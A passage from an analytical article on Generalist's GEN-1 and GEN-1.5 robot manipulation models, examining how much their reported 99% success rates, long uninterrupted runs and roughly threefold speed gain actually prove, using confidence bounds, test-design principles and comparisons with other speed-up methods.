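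Generalist says GEN-1 strengthens its view that further scaling will bring more tasks within reach. That forecast depends partly on what produced the gain. If it came mostly from pretraining, more recordings and computing power should help with many new tasks at once. If it came from practice and tuning on each task, Generalist may have to repeat much of that work for each new customer.

### How much GEN-1.5 still depends on post-training

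Results for GEN-1.5, GEN-1's successor, give some idea of how much task-specific training still matters. Its pretraining had been running for more than eight months. Generalist tested the pretrained model after giving it a single demonstration lasting three to 12 seconds. The demonstration went into the model's short-term memory, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, and did not change its weights. This test produced the 59% average over ten short tasks.

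Ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations per task raised the average success rate from 59% to 83%. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task. On one task, a single step on one minute of data gave 66.5% success. In some cases, however, the model did better with a demonstration in memory than after one to five steps of training on the same demonstrations.

These tasks were much simpler than those behind GEN-1's average. IoT Tech News (2026) lists them:

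- taking money from a purse
- twisting the lid off a glass jar
- folding paper
- stacking two cups
- sweeping up trash with a brush
- opening a book cover
- brushing a cube into a bowl
- turning a phone upside down
- unzipping a pencil pouch
- removing a vacuum pad

The last might be one step in servicing a robot vacuum. If servicing one took five independent steps and the robot completed each 83% of the time, it would finish only 39% of the vacuums. So even after months of further pretraining, a quickly prepared GEN-1.5 was well short of the reliability GEN-1 needed to service 99% of them.

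The sizes of the weight changes support a similar conclusion. Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. When Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1 to use new hands and tools, the weights changed by between 2.5% and 11.4%, and the power screwdriver required more change than the tongs. Generalist has not published the equivalent figure for the tasks involving boxes, phones or vacuums, but it describes GEN-1 as "post-trained to task mastery", which implies many more than ten steps.

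Heavier training may make a model improvise less. Generalist observed that GEN-1.5 improvised more after fewer training steps, presumably because it stayed closer to what it learned in pretraining. But in the same post, the company describes skills learned from a single demonstration as more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning. A buyer may therefore want a different amount of training for a fixed packing station than for a bench where the work changes every hour.

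The published averages cannot rank the models, because they come from different tasks and very different amounts of preparation:

| System | Tasks | Preparation | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, November 2025 experiment | Several sets of tasks | Over 550 hours of task data, pooled | Up to 99% in the best cases |
| GEN-0, April 2026 baseline | Vacuums, boxes and phones | Fine-tuning, with the amount of data not stated | 64% average |
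| GEN-1 | Vacuums, boxes and phones | About one hour of robot data per task; other task data not stated | 99% average |
| GEN-1.5, one demonstration | Ten short tasks | 3 to 12 seconds of data and no training steps | 59% average |
| GEN-1.5, brief training | Ten short tasks | Five minutes of data per task and ten training steps | 83% average |

Generalist has not published a direct comparison of the models, which would require either giving GEN-1 the same five minutes of data on the ten short tasks or fully post-training GEN-1.5 on vacuums, boxes and phones.

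## What 200 boxes in a row proves about reliability

Generalist also published long runs in which GEN-1 repeated one task without help. In the videos it packs over 1,800 blocks in a row, folds over 200 boxes, services over 200 robot vacuums, packs over 100 phones and folds 86 T-shirts. For the sixth task, kitting auto parts, the company gives no count, only a duration of more than an hour. Blocks, T-shirts and auto parts have no published success rates, so these runs provide the only public figures on how reliably GEN-1 handles them. Five of the runs have repetition counts, which the 99% averages lack, so readers can calculate how much evidence of reliability they provide.

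### Runs without intervention and runs without an error

Generalist describes all six runs as "without intervention", meaning that nobody had to correct, reset or help the robot. This is a weaker claim than "without an error", because some mistakes need no help. As with the success rates, a box with a crushed corner may have counted as finished, so the 200 boxes may include some that an inspector would reject.

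Generalist does not say what it counted as an intervention either. Somebody has to bring flat cardboard and take away the finished boxes, and most people would not call that helping the robot. But a person restocking the table might also straighten a crooked stack, which makes the next box easier. Captions mark four of the six long recordings "50x", presumably the playback speed, and at that speed two seconds of help would take up about one frame. Nothing suggests that anyone did help, but a viewer would have trouble ruling it out from the videos, and even more trouble spotting a dented corner.

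### How likely a long run is

Suppose for now that the runs contained no failures, and that every attempt has the same probability of success $p$, whatever happened before it. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then

$$P = p^n$$

A robot with a true success rate of 99% would get through 86 T-shirts without a failure about 42% of the time, 100 phones about 37% of the time and 200 boxes about 13% of the time. Its chance of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure is about one in 70 million, and it would need a success rate of roughly 99.96% to have an even chance.

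GEN-1 has both a reported 99% success rate and a long run on vacuums, boxes and phones, but completing all three runs would be unlikely at that rate. If its true rate were exactly 99% on all three tasks, the chance of completing every run at the first try would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The true rates may be higher, since Generalist says GEN-1 exceeds 99% on several tasks. The chance rises to 8% at a rate of 99.5% and to 61% at 99.9%. Generalist may also have picked the runs out of longer recordings, or the runs may include failures that nobody had to fix. More than one of these explanations may be true.

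### The lowest success rate that fits a clean run

A buyer knows the length of the run and wants to work back to the success rate. The usual tool is a 95% lower confidence bound, which for a run with no failures is the rate at which a run that long would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $p^n$ equal to 0.05 gives

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The standards organisation ASTM (2023) publishes an equivalent formula for inspectors who have found no defects in a sample. Its table gives 1.49% as the highest plausible defect rate after 200 clean items, so the lowest plausible success rate is about 98.5%. The 95% confidence level means that if many testers used this method, at most one in 20 would state a lower bound above the true success rate.

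The table below applies both formulas to GEN-1's runs, assuming that each run had no failures and was the only one Generalist recorded. For inexact counts such as "over 200", it uses the lowest number that fits.

| Task | Length of run | Chance of such a run at a true rate of 99% | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 42% | 96.6% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 37% | 97.0% |
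| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 13% | 98.5% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 13% | 98.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 1 in 70 million | 99.8% |

Only the run of blocks is long enough to establish a 99% success rate at this level of confidence. The 200 boxes are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 67, and the 86 T-shirts with a rate as high as one in 29. The true failure rates may be much lower.

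The bound also depends on how much confidence the buyer wants. The 200 boxes support a success rate of at least 97.7% at 99% confidence, or at least 99% at about 87% confidence. Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions and gives a lower bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a two-sided 95% bound of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, whereas the one-sided formula used here gives 86.1%. For 200 boxes, the two-sided bound is 98.2% and the one-sided bound is 98.5%.

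A run with no failures gives a lower bound on the success rate but little information about how far above it the true rate lies. Electronics Cooling's *Statistics Corner: A Failure to Fail* (2025) describes the same problem in component testing, where designers hope that nothing breaks but analysts need some failures to estimate reliability. If GEN-1 had failed on six of 2,000 boxes, a buyer would have a useful estimate of its success rate and six examples of what goes wrong.

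Packing one block is a much smaller job than servicing a vacuum, so the counts of 1,800 blocks and 200 vacuums are not directly comparable. If a customer bought blocks in packages of six, 1,800 blocks would make 300 packages, and the same evidence would give a lower bound of 99.0% per package rather than 99.8% per block.

The kitting run has no count, but ASTM's standard also covers events spread over time. If nothing happens during a period $t$, the highest plausible rate of events at 95% confidence is

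$$\lambda_{\text{high}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

After one hour without an intervention, a true rate of three interventions an hour is still plausible. The kitting video therefore shows only that interventions are at least 20 minutes apart on average, far less than a viewer might infer from "more than an hour".

### Runs picked from longer recordings

These bounds all assume that Generalist decided in advance which attempts would count. The company does not say whether it did, or how many other runs it recorded. If it let the robot work for days and published the best stretch, the bounds are too high.

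A robot that keeps working will eventually produce a long run, because every failure simply starts a new count. The average number of attempts it needs to complete its first run of $n$ is

$$E = \frac{1 - p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n}$$

A robot with a true success rate of 99% needs about 650 attempts on average to fold 200 boxes in a row. At GEN-1's speed of 12.1 seconds per box, that is a little over two hours of folding, plus time to fetch cardboard and clear the table. A 98% robot would need about 2,800 attempts, or nine and a half hours. A 97% robot would need around 14,700 attempts, or 49 hours, which a company could still film in a week or two. A 95% robot would need about 570,000 attempts, or 80 days of folding without a break. So even if Generalist picked its best run from many hours of video, GEN-1's success rate at folding boxes under the conditions it filmed is very unlikely to be as low as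 95%, though 97% or 98% is harder to rule out.

Suppose Generalist had recorded 1,000 attempts and looked for an unbroken run of 200 successes anywhere among them. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time has a 1.8% chance of succeeding in all of its first 200 attempts, but about a 27% chance of having such a run somewhere in the 1,000. If the run could come from anywhere in the 1,000, the 95% lower bound on the success rate falls from 98.5% to about 96.9%, so the highest plausible failure rate roughly doubles, from 1.5% to 3.1%.

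Hardly anyone would choose 86 T-shirts as a target, so the run may have stopped because the robot failed on the 87th shirt or because the working day ended. A failure on the 87th shirt would leave the bound at 96.6%, provided that Generalist had fixed the starting point beforehand, because the chance of at least 86 successes before the first failure is still $p^{86}$. The bound does fall if someone looks back over a recording and starts counting just after a failure.

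### Conditions that stay the same during a run

The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays constant. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), a guide to testing contraband detectors, states both conditions. Robot trials easily violate them. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. All three could apply when a robot folds 200 boxes in a row at the same desk. The cardboard probably comes from one batch, the cameras stay where they were calibrated, and the light changes little.

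Suppose a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time on good days and 90% of the time on bad ones, perhaps because damp cardboard bends differently, and half of all days are good. Its average success rate is about 95%. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, the robot would complete a run of 200 about once in 32,000 tries. But it has an 82% chance of completing the run on a good day, and so about a 41% chance on a random day. An observer who saw that run and applied the formula would conclude that the success rate was above 98.5%, although the robot's average over the year is about 95%.

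Changes of this kind happen in practice. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a model that folded T-shirts from several fixed starting arrangements, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same model failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If its true success rate were still 65%, that would happen in about one in 4,400 such sets of eight, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Something in the room had changed, and the researchers noticed only because they had kept the starting arrangements the same.

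GEN-1 has far more pretraining than that model and may be much less sensitive to its surroundings, since GEN-0 ran in a conference hall without new data. But a run in a single place, however long, can't establish this lower sensitivity.

Long runs can expose gradual problems that short, separate tests may miss. Motors warm up, gripper pads wear smooth, scraps of cardboard build up on the table, and a small error in placing one box can disturb the next. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) cites an automated test station that completed about 850 attempts in 24 hours, with three interventions and regular pauses for cooling. At 12 seconds each, however, 200 boxes take only about 40 minutes to fold, which is long enough to reveal a program that slowly loses its place but too short to reveal wear that takes weeks. ASTM's bound applies only if the process remains "in statistical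 control", meaning that it keeps varying as it did during the sample.

### Defining success and intervention

A sound test begins with a written definition of success, because people can disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a case in which three members of the research team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down on the table and tip it over. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends a definition that covers the whole task, including that the cup must end up back on the table without tipping. It also recommends that the designer of the behaviour write the definition and somebody else do the scoring, since a second person is more likely to find gaps in it.

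For a box, the definition of success might require every flap to be closed, every tab to be in its slot and no crease outside the fold lines, all within 30 seconds. The definition of an intervention should cover touching the robot, the box or the table, sending a remote command, and restarting the program. NIST, the US standards institute, is similarly strict in its test method for robots that assemble parts on a board. Any physical or remote interference voids a trial, and the operator has to reset and start again.

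That rule works for measuring what a robot can do on its own, but it would distort a test of reliability. If a robot needed help on ten of 1,000 attempts and succeeded on the rest, voiding those ten would raise its published success rate from 99% to 100%. A buyer's test should count each of them as a failure.

### Fixing the number of trials

The tester should next decide how many attempts to make. Gilliam and colleagues give the smallest number that can establish a success rate $p$ if the robot never fails. At 95% confidence it is

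$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole number. Establishing 99% takes 299 attempts without a failure, and establishing 99.9% takes 2,995. Each further nine multiplies the number by about ten, so 99.99% would take nearly 30,000. Gilliam and colleagues note that such targets can demand impossibly many trials, in which case the tester should look for a method other than pass-fail testing. For a robot, that might mean measuring how close each tab comes to missing its slot.

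By this standard, Generalist's run of 200 boxes was 99 short of the 299 needed to show 99% reliability. At GEN-1's speed, folding another 99 would have taken about 20 minutes. All 299 attempts would take about an hour, and the 2,995 needed for 99.9% would take about ten hours, so the company could easily have run a proper test of this task.

A robot has to be considerably better than 99% to have a good chance of passing the 299-attempt test. One with a true rate of exactly 99% would pass only 5% of the time, and one at 99.5% about 22% of the time. Even at 99.9%, it would fail the test about once in four tries. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer to a good robot:

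| Failures allowed | Attempts needed to establish 99% | Chance that a 99.5% robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

Robot researchers usually make far fewer attempts than Generalist made in these runs. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials they used to calculate a success rate. Among papers that gave a number of real-world trials for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. NIST recommends at least 30 for its assembly boards, and 30 successes out of 30 would establish a success rate of at least about 90.5%. Generalist doesn't state how many trials its averages are based on, but this omission is common in the field.

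Small tests are often adequate in academic work because researchers mostly want to know which of two models is better. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) made 50 real-world attempts per task for each model and set of conditions. The team chose tasks hard enough to bring success rates near 50%, where differences between models show up most clearly. Even 50 successes out of 50 would establish only that the success rate was at least 94.2%, at 95% confidence, but the team was not trying to certify a robot for work.

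Likewise, it is much easier to show that GEN-1 improves on GEN-0 than to show that it succeeds 99% of the time. Suppose GEN-0 had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, close to its 64% average, and GEN-1 in all 20. If the two models were equally good, there would be only a 0.4% chance that all seven failures were GEN-0's. These results would be strong evidence that GEN-1 is better, but they would establish only that its success rate is above 86%. Smaller differences need large tests. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per model to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

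### Varying the starting conditions

The attempts should cover the situations the robot will meet at work. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding models from five starting arrangements of the shirt. Both models always succeeded from three and mostly failed from another. A test of only the three easy arrangements would have shown a 100% success rate for both models, but their overall rates were 72% and 80%.

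NIST's method requires the operator to move both the board and the kit of parts to a new random position and angle before every trial. Neither may be fixed to the table, so a robot that nudges the board has to adjust. A comparable test of box folding would vary the position of the cardboard and the height of the stack, and use cardboard from several production batches. It would also spread the 299 attempts over ten days or more, because running them all in one afternoon would reveal much less about days when the robot performs poorly.

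Two models being compared should face the same variety. For each starting arrangement, the Toyota team tested every model, in random order, before moving on to the next arrangement. Between trials, the operator used an image of the desired scene, laid over the live camera view, to put the objects back in nearly the same places.

Some conditions will remain untested, and the report should list them. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a standard card for publishing robot results. It would include the number of trials, the number and type of interventions, the duration, the setup effort and the known exclusions. Researchers would write "not measured" for any item they had not measured, which would at least stop readers from assuming a good result.

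### Blinding the scorer

Scoring errors matter little when a robot fails half the time, but they can outnumber the real failures when it fails once in a hundred attempts. In the Toyota study, the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. A separate group then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of those it checked. That rate is low for human judgement, but it is more than twice GEN-1's reported failure rate. In a test of 1,000 boxes with ten true failures, the same rate of disagreement would affect about 23 verdicts.

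Missed failures are the greater danger in a long clean run, because a false alarm would end the run and someone would look into it. If an inspector misses a share $m$ of bad items, ASTM's highest plausible failure rate becomes

$$f_{\text{high}} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{1 - m}$$

If an inspector misses one bad box in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate after 200 boxes without a recorded failure rises from 1.49% to 1.65%. If the inspector misses half of the bad boxes, as someone watching a fast video might, it rises to about 3%.

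Even with only one robot in the test, the tester can mix its boxes with boxes that people folded and ask an inspector to sort the good from the bad without knowing which ones the robot folded. That would also show how often people's boxes fail, a useful comparison for a buyer.

Testing by an outside laboratory would remove another source of bias. NIST plans to build shared equipment for testing humanoid robots. Manufacturers will be able to use it themselves or have their robots tested at NIST or a participating facility, according to The Robot Report. The plan may not cover GEN-1, because Generalist usually demonstrates it on a pair of arms at a desk. NIST also plans to publish aggregated results, which might not help someone choosing between two products.

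### Counting every attempt

Once the test begins, the tester should record every attempt, including failures that someone might blame on a bad sheet of cardboard or a loose cable. Some exclusions are reasonable, but the tester should write the rules for them beforehand and publish how many attempts were excluded. The Toyota team did some of this. It reported that it had corrected the scores of five attempts after its check, and that missing data had left some simulated tasks with fewer trials than planned.

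Repeating a whole test until the robot passes has the same effect as picking the best run. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of folding 299 boxes without a failure, but the chance that it does so at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. Practice runs are fine, and NIST encourages operators to rehearse its standard tests, as long as the company says which attempt is the real test before that attempt begins.

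It also helps to keep the results in order. NIST recommends checking repeated trials for correlation, which for a robot can be as simple as seeing whether the failures bunch together. Five failures within ten minutes suggest that something changed, perhaps because someone knocked a camera, and a buyer could fix that, whereas five scattered over 1,000 boxes suggest occasional bad luck.

### Choosing a stopping rule

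Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the results look good enough is a mistake, because the tester can wait for a lucky streak. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) points out that adding trials after an inconclusive result has the same flaw. The paper introduces a sequential test called STEP, which lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials. The tester chooses the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand, and STEP sets a stricter threshold at each check to account for the repeated checking. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

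A later method, N-SCORE, also makes use of partial success. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each attempt a progress score between 0 and 1. Their method keeps a running total $X$ that starts at 1, and after each pair of attempts it updates the total by

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two robots' scores and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the total reacts. The method chooses $\xi$ from earlier results only. The total works like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. If the new robot is no better than the old one, the total has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore watch continuously and stop as soon as it gets there. On existing data from real and simulated robots, N-SCORE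 needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number.

A tester can use the same principle to check a single robot against a target of 99%. The tester starts with a total of 1, multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 (about 1.008) after each success and by 0.002/0.01 (0.2) after each failure, and stops when it reaches 20. A robot with a true rate of 99% or lower has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Without any failures, the test takes 373 attempts, 74 more than the fixed test of 299. Each failure adds about 200 successes to the requirement instead of ending the test, and the tester can continue for as long as necessary.

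Any such result applies only to the version of the system that the company tested. *Physical AI* notes that even a change in how often the software sends commands alters the system being tested, and Generalist has been improving GEN-1 almost daily. Repeating several hundred trials after every update would be impractical for slow tasks such as servicing vacuums. Between full tests, a company could use a sequential comparison with partial credit to check that an update hasn't made the robot worse. It could then repeat the full test before changing the success rate it promises to customers.

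## How the threefold speed gain was measured

Generalist published task times for only two of GEN-1's six tasks. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds. GEN-0 and π0, a robot model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, each took roughly 34 seconds with identical boxes. GEN-1 packed a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, compared with about 43 seconds for GEN-0.

Both comparisons give a ratio of 2.8, so the headline figure of "roughly 3x" is 2.8 rounded up. Generalist writes "up to ~3x" elsewhere in the post. The announcement does not show how much faster GEN-1 is at folding T-shirts, kitting auto parts, packing blocks or servicing vacuums.

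### What the stopwatch includes

For boxes, timing starts when the robot touches the box "for the purpose of folding" and stops when the folding is complete. Generalist says it chose this rule to allow comparison, which is sensible because robots in different videos do different things before and after the fold. Generalist gives no timing rule for phones.

The rule measures task time and leaves out the rest of the cycle: fetching a flat sheet, putting the finished box somewhere and getting ready for the next one. If that handling takes $h$ seconds per box with either model, the gain over a full cycle is

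$$\frac{34 + h}{12.1 + h}$$

If handling added five seconds to both models' times, GEN-1 would be 2.3 times as fast as GEN-0, and if it added ten seconds, GEN-1 would be twice as fast. The ratio would stay at 2.8 if GEN-1 also did the handling 2.8 times as fast, but Generalist has not published cycle times for either model.

Choosing the starting moment is also partly a judgement. A robot that lifts a sheet off a stack and squares it up on the table has touched the cardboard but may not have started folding it. If the person timing the videos was off by one second on each, in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.2.

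Generalist does not say how many folds it timed, or whether 12.1 seconds is an average or the fastest time. Its side-by-side videos show a running stopwatch for each robot, so each time may come from a single filmed attempt. If so, the average is probably higher, because GEN-1 sometimes slips and grasps again, and a company would likely show off its robot's speed with a clip that has no slips.

### How far to trust times taken from videos

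Generalist links to a published video as the source for each of the earlier box times, including GEN-0's. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) describes how the robot assembles a flattened box but gives no time, so the 34 seconds for π0 seems to be Generalist's own timing of a competitor's video. Anyone can check it with a stopwatch if the video plays at normal speed and has no cuts.

The time a robot takes to fold a box in a video may not be its fastest. Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024, 17 months before GEN-1, and was trying to show that a general-purpose model could assemble a box at all, so it had little reason to make the robot work quickly. The arms and grippers may also have differed, and hardware can limit speed regardless of the model. In an early fastener-sorting demonstration, Generalist found that motor torque limited its cycle time.

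Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, from November 2025, is a better comparison because its training rewarded speed. Generalist says it also took about 34 seconds, on "a comparable but distinct box". *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* describes GEN-1's box folding as an attempt to precisely replicate a four-hour video of the Physical Intelligence model, but Generalist says only GEN-0 and π0 used identical boxes. Physical Intelligence says its later model π0.7 works at the same speed as the π\*0.6 versions trained for single tasks, so this doesn't suggest the company had a much faster box folder.

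These weaknesses cast more doubt on how much faster GEN-1 is than on whether it is faster. Even if π0 could have folded the box in 25 seconds at its fastest, GEN-1 would still be twice as fast. The phone comparison does not rely on a rival's video, but Generalist does not say whether GEN-0 and GEN-1 ran on the same arms, or whether anyone had tried to make GEN-0 fast.

The announcement gives no human time for either task, so a buyer can't tell how GEN-1 compares with the worker it might replace. Generalist says that GEN-1 can work faster than its human demonstrations, but not how long those demonstrations took or whether people recorded them by teleoperation, which is slow. A useful test would time practised packers on the same boxes under the same rule, once with bare hands and once with Generalist's gripper devices. The difference would show how much the grippers slow the work.

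### Why moving faster is hard

A robot cannot simply replay a slow movement at a higher speed. Playing it 2.8 times as fast multiplies every velocity by 2.8 and every acceleration by 2.8², or about 7.8. The motors must exert far more force to start and stop the arms, and whatever the robot is carrying pulls harder against the grip. An arm that can't keep up falls behind its commands and rounds off the corners of its intended path.

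Objects also behave differently at higher speeds. When a robot moves slowly, a sheet of cardboard is nearly at rest at every moment, so the robot can ignore momentum. When it moves faster, a flap keeps swinging after the finger has stopped, and a sheet that friction held in place may begin to slide. *VOLT* (2026), which introduces a method for speeding up robots, gives the example of a robot that spills a cup of water when engineers accelerate the whole movement evenly.

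Moving faster also blurs the robot's camera images more and carries it farther before it can react. If its hand moves at half a metre a second, a camera exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the image by 5 millimetres, and a delay of a tenth of a second between image and response lets the hand travel 5 centimetres. At 2.8 times the speed, those distances become 14 millimetres and 14 centimetres. Generalist wrote that in its early box-closing demonstration, the robot had to line up flaps on both sides at once to within millimetres, so errors of this size matter.

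Some tasks get harder when the robot slows down. In another of Generalist's early demonstrations, a robot took Lego apart and threw the bricks into bins, and a brick thrown too slowly falls short. Most packing work can be done slowly, which is one reason people who record demonstrations tend to be cautious. According to *VOLT*, they work slowly to avoid errors, and a model trained by imitation copies their pace.

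### Getting faster through practice

Generalist attributes GEN-1's speed to learning from experience, a new version of its method for running the network in real time, and pretraining on people working quickly. It has published no measurements of how learning from experience affected speed, but Physical Intelligence has described in detail how practice made its own robots faster.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, first trained a model on demonstrations of a task and then had robots attempt it. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct mistakes. The method scored each time step $t$ as

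$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt ends in success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it ends in failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A successful attempt lasting 600 steps therefore scores about −600 in total and one lasting 1,000 steps about −1,000, so faster successes score better.

A second network learned to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remained before success. If a stretch of movement brought the robot closer to finishing than this network had predicted, the method labelled it "good". The robot's model then trained on both good and bad movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot worked, engineers set the label to "good" so that the model would produce good movements. A robot can outpace its demonstrations this way by combining the quickest parts of many attempts, including its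 own.

How strictly the team labelled practice data as good affected how much speed the robot gained. On most tasks, about 40% of the data counted as good. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team cut this to about 10%, because imitation had produced a robot that was reliable but slow. The robot practised in two rounds of 300 attempts, spread over four machines, without human corrections. The first round raised its success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made it faster. Over both rounds, throughput (successful folds per hour) rose by 50%.

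Box assembly took more practice, with two rounds that each had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice its starting level after the second. The final model folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the 600-second limit, and most of its failures came from running out of time. The full task also included picking up the cardboard sheet and placing the finished box in a crate, so its throughput isn't comparable with Generalist's 12.1 seconds.

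Generalist's figure of 2.8 is a ratio of times alone. Throughput rises both when the robot works faster and when fewer attempts fail. If success had risen from 60% to 90%, for example, the robot would have needed to work only a third faster to double its throughput.

Physical Intelligence used 1,920 box attempts over the two rounds, whereas an hour of folding at GEN-0's pace would contain only about 106. Generalist's task is shorter, but the difference in attempts makes it more likely that some of GEN-1's practice fell outside its "one hour of robot data".

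Amin and colleagues found that human corrections did little to make robots faster. An operator can help a robot recover from a mistake but can't easily speed up its ordinary movements. Once the shirt-folding robot was nearly as fast as the person who had recorded its demonstrations, it became difficult even to give corrections.

### Computing the next movement during the current one

A robot loses time if it has to stop while the network plans its next movement. Suppose the network takes 0.2 seconds to plan a movement that lasts half a second. A robot that pauses for each plan then needs 0.7 seconds per movement. If engineers make the movement 2.8 times as fast, it lasts 0.18 seconds but the pause still lasts 0.2, so the robot is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Planning the next movement during the current one removes most of the pause.

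Because of the overlap, the images used for each new plan are already 0.2 seconds old when the movement begins, so the network has to account for where the hands and the cardboard will be by then. If it does this incorrectly, the arms jerk when one plan replaces another.

Generalist calls its approach Harmonic Reasoning. When it introduced the idea with GEN-0, the company said only that its models learn "to simultaneously think and act seamlessly". *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* quotes a slightly fuller definition, in which "asynchronous, continuous-time streams of sensing and acting tokens" interact. Tokens are the small units of data a network processes. The definition suggests that sensor readings keep arriving and commands keep going out without either waiting for the other. The newsletter criticizes Generalist for providing no more detail than this.

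GEN-1 uses what Generalist calls "an evolution" of Harmonic Reasoning, but the company does not explain what changed. It also wrote its own low-level processor code and developed new forms of paged attention, which organises the memory a network uses for earlier inputs. The code and the paged attention could both shorten the delay between seeing and acting, but Generalist has not published that delay for GEN-0 or GEN-1. The delay cannot be calculated from the 100 commands a second that Generalist reports for other models, because a network can plan dozens of commands from a single image.

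### Whether fast human examples make a fast robot

Generalist's third explanation is that its pretraining recordings come from people working at close to their natural speed. The company says that after a few minutes, operators of its handheld devices stop planning each finger movement and react instead. A model trained on these recordings should learn how objects behave when hands move quickly, even if it has never seen the particular box.

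This alone cannot explain much of GEN-1's lead over GEN-0, because GEN-0 also learned from these devices and used Harmonic Reasoning. Yet GEN-0 took about as long to fold an identical box as π0, which had learned from robot data. More recordings at the same pace are unlikely to have made GEN-1 almost three times as fast.

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments on DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations, the fastest recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the collection as a whole, but a model trained only on those recordings ran just 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the full collection.

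That experiment used demonstrations on robots, not by people holding grippers. Other researchers do see value in human speed. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) uses recordings of people to set a robot's pace, arguing that methods based only on robot data have no outside reference for how fast a task should go. Human examples may also help a model learn from practice. A robot can learn to prefer a quick tuck only if it sometimes tries one, and a model that has seen many quick tucks is more likely to try.

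Practice therefore seems the most likely main cause of the speed difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1, with faster computation and smoother motor control making the higher speeds usable. Generalist could test this by timing GEN-1 before and after its practice.

### Other ways to outpace the demonstrations

Several research groups have made robots faster without large amounts of practice, mostly by changing the timing of demonstrations. They generally speed up the easy parts of a task and keep the delicate parts slow. For example, a robot can reach for a cup quickly but should slow down before lifting it.

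The methods differ in how they find the delicate parts. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) first trains a model on the original demonstrations and measures how much its predicted actions vary at each moment. Where the predictions are nearly identical, the task probably requires precision, so the method speeds up that part less. The resulting robots worked up to three times as fast without completing fewer tasks, and some succeeded more often because a shorter task involves fewer decisions that can go wrong. *VOLT* instead uses vision and language models to divide up the demonstrations, and reports speeds up to 2.57 times those of ordinary imitation at similar success rates.

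*SAIL* (2025), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, changes how the robot runs a trained model. It keeps successive plans consistent, gives the motors targets they can follow at high speed, slows down for complicated movements and schedules commands to allow for delays. Across 12 tasks, it reached up to four times the demonstration speed in simulation and up to 3.2 times on real robots. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses practice, but only to train a small additional model that sets how fast the original model runs at each moment.

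These gains are maximums, and moving faster can make a robot less reliable. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* cites a test in which SAIL stacked three cups in 14.71 seconds, at 1.76 times the original pace, but succeeded only 40% of the time. The paper's model stacked them in about 3.5 seconds, 4.2 times as fast as SAIL, and succeeded more than twice as often. On 120 simulated tasks, it also succeeded more often than a model sped up evenly by the same factor. At 2.4 times the original speed, its movements had 52% less jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

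GEN-1's 2.8-fold speed gain is therefore in the range that other methods have reached, though the baselines differ. Most of these papers measure speed against the demonstrations or a model trained on them, while Generalist compares GEN-1 with earlier robot models. If GEN-1's demonstrations took 34 seconds per box, its gain over them would be close to SAIL's best on real robots, but if they took 15 seconds, GEN-1 would be only about a quarter faster than the human demonstrators. GEN-1 stands out for combining its speed gain with a reported success rate of 99%.

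### Good boxes per hour

A buyer cares about the number of correctly folded boxes, which depends on both speed and success. If a robot succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts and each takes $t$ seconds, it produces

$$\frac{3600\,p}{t}$$

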